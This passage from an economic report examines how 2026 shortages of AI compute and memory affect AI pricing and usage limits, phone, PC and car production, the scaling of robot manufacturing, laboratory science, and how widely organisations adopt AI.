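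The people who lost out were mostly heavy users on flat-rate plans, especially those who worked at busy times, and people who made videos with Sora. Customers who pay for each token faced fewer limits. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, told the magazine that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, so a $20 subscription can use more than $20 of compute. Providers would have to limit such plans even if chips were plentiful, so the stricter limits at peak hours are better evidence of a shortage.

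Providers also choose how much compute to offer customers. Heim mentions reports that about 60% of their compute goes to research and development. A company with that split could serve two and a half times as many requests if it stopped all research, but it would fall behind its rivals.

Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices, but expects prices to eventually determine who gets computing power. Higher prices would affect some uses much more than others. Suppose an engineer costs a company $800 a day and uses AI as heavily as the average Meta employee. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, the AI costs about $60 a day. If its price doubled, the total would rise from $860 to $920, or 7%, and the company would probably keep paying. A free website that uses the same model to summarise articles might have to close.

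Customers can also switch to cheaper models. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, which was about as capable as the best OpenAI model of nine months earlier. A company that could no longer afford GPT-5.5 would lose less than a year of progress by switching. Scarce compute would stop a whole industry from using AI only if the industry's work required the best models but wasn't valuable enough to justify their price.

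AI output had become much cheaper by November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage for customers, even if the leading developers were still short of chips.

### Phones and computers

The memory shortage did much more damage. AI data centres use both ordinary memory and HBM, which takes three to four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), AI orders and long-term contracts take up about half of the memory makers' available capacity.

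By the third quarter of 2026, memory cost phone makers about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts shipments that quarter at 255 million phones, after the largest yearly fall of any quarter so far. Its December forecast, as Mediasat reports it, has the market shrinking again in 2027:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
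| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Revenue from phones | about $580 billion | about $640 billion | $650 billion |
| Personal computers shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The approximate figures follow from IDC's growth rates. The computer total for 2027 would be the lowest since 2005.

Phone makers as a group would earn more from fewer phones. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall by 353 million over the two years, more than the fall in the whole market, so shipments of more expensive phones would rise slightly, from 737 million to 773 million. Part of that rise comes from phones moving into the higher price group as prices increase. For example, a phone that used to cost $180 may now cost $220.

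Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. Suppose a $150 phone contains $20 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If memory becomes 4.5 times as expensive, the cheap phone costs $70 more to make, which is almost half its price. The expensive phone costs $210 more, about a fifth of its price.

Third-quarter shipments fit this explanation. According to IDC figures in IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026), Apple's shipments fell 4% and Samsung's 6%, while those of Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, which sell more cheap phones, fell 29–35%. Poorer regions are also expected to lose more. For 2027, IDC forecasts a fall of 20% in the Middle East and Africa and only 3% in the United States, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

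IDC's forecast for 2027 is much less certain than the fall already recorded. IDC has cut it by 72 million phones since August, and a rival firm, Counterpoint, expects shipments to fall by 6%, about half as much as IDC does. Some companies made extra phones late in 2026 because they expected parts to become even scarcer. If those phones don't sell, the companies may have to discount them.

Small manufacturers have trouble getting memory at all. Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'* reports that Apple, Amazon and Microsoft can sign long-term contracts for large amounts, while staff at smaller firms search eBay, contact hundreds of brokers and buy as few as five chips at a time. Apacer, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, took out loans so that it could buy chips whenever they became available. IDC expects no easing of the shortage before the second half of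 2028, and thinks the first new capacity will go to AI and other servers, which are more profitable for memory makers.

### Cars

Cars need memory for their screens, driver assistance and entertainment systems. The price of LPDDR4, an older type of memory that many cars use, rose about 70% in the year to January 2026, according to S&P Global's *What the DRAM chip shortage really means for OEM strategy in 2026* (2026).

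Carmakers can usually pay the higher memory prices. If memory that used to cost $100 becomes 4.5 times as expensive, it adds $350 to the cost of a car, or less than 1% of a $40,000 price. S&P Global's *2025–2026 DRAM Shortage* (2026) therefore predicted that, at least at first, the shortage would raise costs and reduce features rather than idle production lines as in 2021. The 2021 shortage involved simple chips found in nearly every vehicle, and factories couldn't quickly make more of them.

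The prediction has held up so far. *GM shares sink as full-year profit forecast misses Wall Street estimates* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that General Motors expects higher costs for commodities, logistics and chips to total about $2 billion in 2026. That is about 1% of its sales, and chips account for only part of it. The company's core profit still rose 22% in the third quarter. In India, Tata Motors paid more for chips but had lost no production by November, according to *Indian auto companies face cost pressures amid AI-led chip shortage* (Das, 2026).

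Carmakers are also trying to secure future supplies. Ford followed General Motors in signing a long-term contract with Micron (Mishra, 2026, *Ford signs long-term chip supply deal with Micron, following GM*). The Indian company Mahindra has been stockpiling memory despite high prices.

Conditions could get worse in 2027. InsideEVs' *The AI Boom Is Creating A New Supply Chain Headache For Automakers* quotes the finance head of Aumovio, a German parts supplier, who expects chip costs to "explode" and says the company's suppliers could sell twice their capacity to data centres. Nexperia and STMicroelectronics, which sell the simpler chips that cars need, say manufacturers are moving away from them. Both chipmakers would gain if carmakers rushed to order, an incentive that Aumovio, as a buyer, does not share.

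S&P Global expects memory makers to stop supplying older types of memory, such as LPDDR4, after 2027, whatever carmakers offer to pay. A carmaker still using LPDDR4 would then have to redesign the car's electronics or use up its remaining stocks. The shift to newer memory could halt production of these models, even though the parts cost little compared with the car.

### Robots

If AI software became able to control robots that do most manual work, companies would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how fast they could do so if demand suddenly jumped at the end of 2027:

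| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly output by the end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Building factories causes the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai car factory began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months. In most Western countries, a new factory would take two years or more, though converting a car factory takes only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times as much as Tesla's plant in Texas has.

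The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the hips and four cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, and both figures lead to the same limit:

3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids per year

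That is 30 times as many as companies built in 2025, but it assumes that no other buyers get any reducers. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful by comparison.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no cleanroom. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10x to 30x if demand surged. Their estimates for humanoids are below the 10–30 million a year they get by applying the growth of wartime industries to robots. During the Second World War, for example, growth in American tank production sped up from 2.6x to 4.5x per year.

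AI chips seem less likely than reducers to limit the supply of humanoid robots. Even if each of 10 million humanoids carried as much computing power as an H100, together they would need about 1% of the 750 million H100 equivalents that the industry would sell in 2030 at Dean's growth rate. A shortage of compute could still delay the robots by slowing the training of their software. Denain and Rivière's estimates apply only once that software exists, and they assume that people, not superintelligent AI, manage the expansion.

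For now, the robots' limited usefulness holds them back more than reducers or chips do. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, puts 2025 production slightly higher, at over 20,000 humanoids, but only about 10% of them were used in real-world applications. Most of the rest were used for research, data collection or entertainment.

### Laboratory science

In laboratory science, the slow step is often a physical experiment. For example, biologists who want a drug to block a particular protein often look for a binder, a smaller protein that attaches to it. Designing a new binder has historically taken months per target.

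Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22–35% of the binders Claude designed worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, which makes the result more credible than if Anthropic had tested them itself. But such tests still take weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

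Suppose design used to take 12 weeks and testing took 4. If AI cuts design to one day, the project takes just over 4 weeks instead of 16. Ten times as much compute could then save less than a day. More laboratory robots or a faster test would save much more time.

AI can reduce the number of laboratory tests needed by suggesting better candidates. To find ten working binders, a team with a typical success rate has to test 67 to 100 designs, but at Claude's rates it needs only about 30 to 45. Extra compute might therefore speed up laboratory work if it made each design more likely to succeed, but it could also overwhelm laboratories with new ideas to test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that without new investment in testing, easily generated hypotheses will move the backlog to laboratory testing.

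The balance is different in fields where computers can also check results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science as examples, because researchers there can search for, work out and check results entirely on a computer. More chips could speed up all these steps. In other fields, the paper predicts that physical evidence, trust and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions will become the scarcer inputs.

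### Why organisations use less AI than the chips allow

The gap between capacity and use at the end of 2025 suggests chips weren't the main limit on how widely organisations adopted AI. By Epoch AI's figures, less than half of the world's AI compute could have served all the tokens people were using, even with a large model. The comparison ignores peak hours and the chips developers kept for research, but the gap was more than tenfold.

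In mid-2025, more than half of the software developers surveyed did not use AI every day, although coding was already one of its best-established uses and a basic subscription cost $20 a month. Neither a lack of chips nor the price can easily explain why so many didn't use it daily. Some may have found the tools unhelpful, and others may have worked for employers that didn't allow them. The survey figure alone doesn't show how much each reason mattered, and the tools have improved a lot since.

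Companies that encourage AI still differ widely in how much of it they use. Apple's reported allowance of $300 a day would buy at least five times as many tokens as Meta's employees used on average, though some of that difference may arise because one figure is a maximum and the other an average. Managers set these budgets and decide whether to change how people work so that AI can take over whole tasks. A chip shortage affects these decisions mainly through the price of AI.

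If organisations adapted quickly, chips could soon become the limit. If each of the 30 million software engineers used as many Kimi K2.6 tokens as Apple's allowance buys, they would need about 8.7 billion output tokens per second. At the input lengths typical of coding agents, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could produce only 6 billion.
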